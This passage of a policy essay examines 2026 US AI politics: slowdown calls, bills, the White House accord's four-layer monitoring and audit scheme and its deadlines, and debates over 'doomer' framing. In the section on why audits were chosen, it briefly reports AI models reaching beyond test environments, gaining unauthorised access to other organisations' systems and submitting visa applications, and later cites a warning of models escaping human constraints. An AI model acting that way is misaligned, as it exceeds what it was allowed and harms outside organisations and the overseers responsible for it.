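In September, after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Scribner reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by calling on senators to meet about the danger. Two weeks later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Few legislators have reacted so openly and quickly to the doomer framing. But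 Sanders already criticized big technology companies, so he may have needed little persuading.

Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the call as a rare moment of agreement between rival companies.

Congress was also under pressure. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, presents this as a response to panic. But lawmakers didn't agree on a remedy. Democrats were generally more willing to regulate, though views varied widely within both parties (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). Senators in separate bipartisan talks disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan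 AI safety talks*). By September 29 it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

| What people asked for in 2026 | Who asked | What they had by early December |
|---|---|---|
| International tools for slowing AI research | Employees, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic | No agreement |
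| Outside evaluators inside companies | Amodei | METR at Anthropic, and a promise of auditors from six companies |
| Shared limits on the rate of progress | Amodei | No limits |
| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | A bill |

### The White House Accord

The promise of auditors came on September 29, the day the Senate talks stalled. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch with technology executives. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

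1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

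Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accountant and an audit committee. The structure therefore comes as much from ordinary corporate practice as from either framing of AI risk.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord includes a version of the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluation, and part of the second, common standards, but it doesn't limit the rate of progress. It created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only a start, while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

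Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it. In October, the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

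The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the task force and the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
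| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The published commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish and leave open how much they may see. An audit at either the lowest or the second-highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would meet the commitment to hire an auditor, although the first takes weeks and the second takes years.

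There may also be too few auditors. If each of the six companies hosted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, together they would need 36 experienced evaluators by December 31.

### Why audits and not a slowdown?

The summer's incidents best explain when the White House acted and what the accord covers. The companies promise in the accord to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The December statement repeats the concern in nearly the same words, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force's first action also followed an incident. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa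 applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

But the incidents don't explain why the government settled for audits. OpenAI and Anthropic had each halted some development over safety concerns, then resumed after adding safeguards. Officials could have asked every company to do the same.

The industry's wishes explain the form of the accord better, since companies that write their own rules will usually prefer ones that nobody can enforce. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation at a state dinner the week before between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the executives. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*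 (Stan, 2026) adds that Huang and government officials helped shape the text, which sets no penalties.

The industry was divided. Altman and Musk had supported Amodei's call to slow down, and Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch but didn't sign. The accord reflects the preferences of the executives who drafted it, and the other signatories could accept it because it asked for so little.

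The administration already preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach Vance praised, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Two days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

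Competition with China helps explain why the accord does not limit the speed of AI development. Scribner describes the worry that any move to slow American companies would give China an advantage. Competition does not explain well why the audits are voluntary, because a law requiring the same audits would not necessarily have slowed companies more. Warner had argued two weeks earlier, in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), that the US could strengthen safety without losing the race.

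Public opinion may have affected the accord's timing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that midterm elections were five weeks away and that many communities were fighting new data centres. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI would be good. If voters had set the terms, the accord would probably have included some kind of slowdown. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025.

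The framings seem to have had less effect on the choice. Threat analysis supplied some of the vocabulary in the accord's first layer, which mentions alignment, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical dangers. The doomer framing may have helped create the pressure that made executives and officials want an agreement, but Trump gave no sign of accepting that framing.

The events of 2023 offer a rough comparison. People also called for a pause then, and the White House got companies to agree to voluntary testing, although Biden was president and no AI agents had broken into other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made promises both times. The clearest similarities are that the government had no new legislation and companies were willing to promise tests. Two cases can't prove that these conditions produced the result, but they are a reason to doubt that describing the risk differently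 would have been enough to change it.

### "Doomer" as a political attack

Trump called AI doomerism a hoax the same month he signed the accord. The label let him dismiss the people warning about AI while accepting some of the safeguards they wanted. Amodei had become a "MAGA bogeyman", in Basu's phrase, but he signed the accord alongside the president.

The attack probably makes some remedies harder to propose. A Republican who supports a pause risks sounding like someone the president has mocked, whereas one who supports stopping AI from hacking companies doesn't. But the label hasn't united the party, as Hawley's campaign for a vote shows.

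On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he asked Congress to put the term into law. This has also complicated the debate, because Sanders and Casar use almost the same word for the one kind of AI they want to ban. A voter who has learned the government's meaning could think their bill would ban all AI, including chatbots and spam filters.

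### Does risk talk serve the industry?

An opposite accusation is that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes it in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. In 1953, American tobacco executives agreed to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives found a better method, drawing attention to enormous future dangers. In this account, present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes then look small, and only the companies seem qualified to control what they have made.

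He points out that executives who signed the 2023 letter didn't stop their own work. He notes that von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds after repeating the warning about extinction, and says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He doubts that anyone planned this in secret, and thinks it more likely that executives saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

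Parts of Kayser-Bril's history are doubtful. He says that official US documents from years such as 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but the Obama White House's report had mentioned extinction before setting it aside. He also dates von der Leyen's push to a few months after her speech, but the main attempt to weaken the rules for general-purpose models in late 2023 came from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect European AI companies. The Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the act only in November 2025. The act that passed in 2024 did regulate present harms, including discrimination in hiring.

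The theory is also hard to reconcile with how companies behave. If warnings of catastrophe served them, they should have welcomed SB 1047, but several of them fought it. Huang should welcome doomsday narratives, but he attacks them. In 2026 the companies obtained self-regulation from a president who called doomerism a hoax, so they evidently didn't need the doomer framing to get it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no good evidence that warnings of catastrophe make readers less concerned about present harms.

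Kayser-Bril's claims about the effects of warnings are better supported than the claims about motives. Warnings can help even a company that believes them, because they make its product sound powerful and make its staff the natural experts for officials to consult. They also don't seem to put off investors. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu. But companies have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus, so that warning isn't evidence of a sales strategy.

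### Research on texts and officials

Few researchers have measured whether either framing changes policy. Bareis and colleagues say that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping political decisions, but they support this with only a handful of examples in their introduction. Their own research reviews 81 academic papers, selected from 233 they found by searching two databases in September 2024. They concluded that many of these papers make bold claims without much support, compare machines with people too readily, and neglect politics, infrastructure and the power of large companies. They want regulators to look at how people build and use AI now, because any future catastrophe would depend on those conditions.

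That is a useful criticism of the papers, but it doesn't show what legislators read. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and their review leaves those out. One of their examples is also evidence against their argument. They say Vance's ties to investors such as Marc Andreessen helped bring extinction risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen has campaigned against regulating AI on such grounds, and Vance said in Paris that he wouldn't talk about safety.

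*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares three competing visions of AI through one text each: MIRI's *The Problem*, a manifesto by Andreessen, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. They argue that all three treat the path of technology as largely fixed, which narrows the policies that people consider. This doesn't fit MIRI well, since its main argument is that people can choose not to build superintelligence. Comparing three texts also can't show how officials responded to them. An earlier study they cite got closer to lawmaking by examining 302 responses to the draft AI Act. It found that companies, campaigners and other groups described the problem in different ways, often at odds with the lawmakers' view.

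Surveys of officials give a more direct measure. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **All officials** | 56% | 74% |
| **Democrats** | 75% | 84% |
| **Republicans** | 43% | 68% |

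The overall rise of 18 points is about three times the margin of error for samples of this size, and the gap between the parties halved. The share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

The survey can't separate the effects of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the first wave of extinction warnings, because all three arrived between the two rounds. The statement on extinction came out while the second round was under way. Hatz and colleagues also didn't survey state or federal officials, who write most of the laws discussed here. More than half of the local officials they surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

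Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate. Persuading an official that AI is dangerous may therefore do little to determine which remedy they support.

### A warning from Beijing

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

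If Chinese leaders share this view, it weakens one of the main American objections to a pause, that China would never slow down. The essay followed both the summer's incidents and the autumn's public appeals, so we can't tell from the timing what prompted it. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and Chinese officials could use its warning to justify a treaty, stricter control of their own companies, or a faster national programme so that the first superintelligence isn't American.
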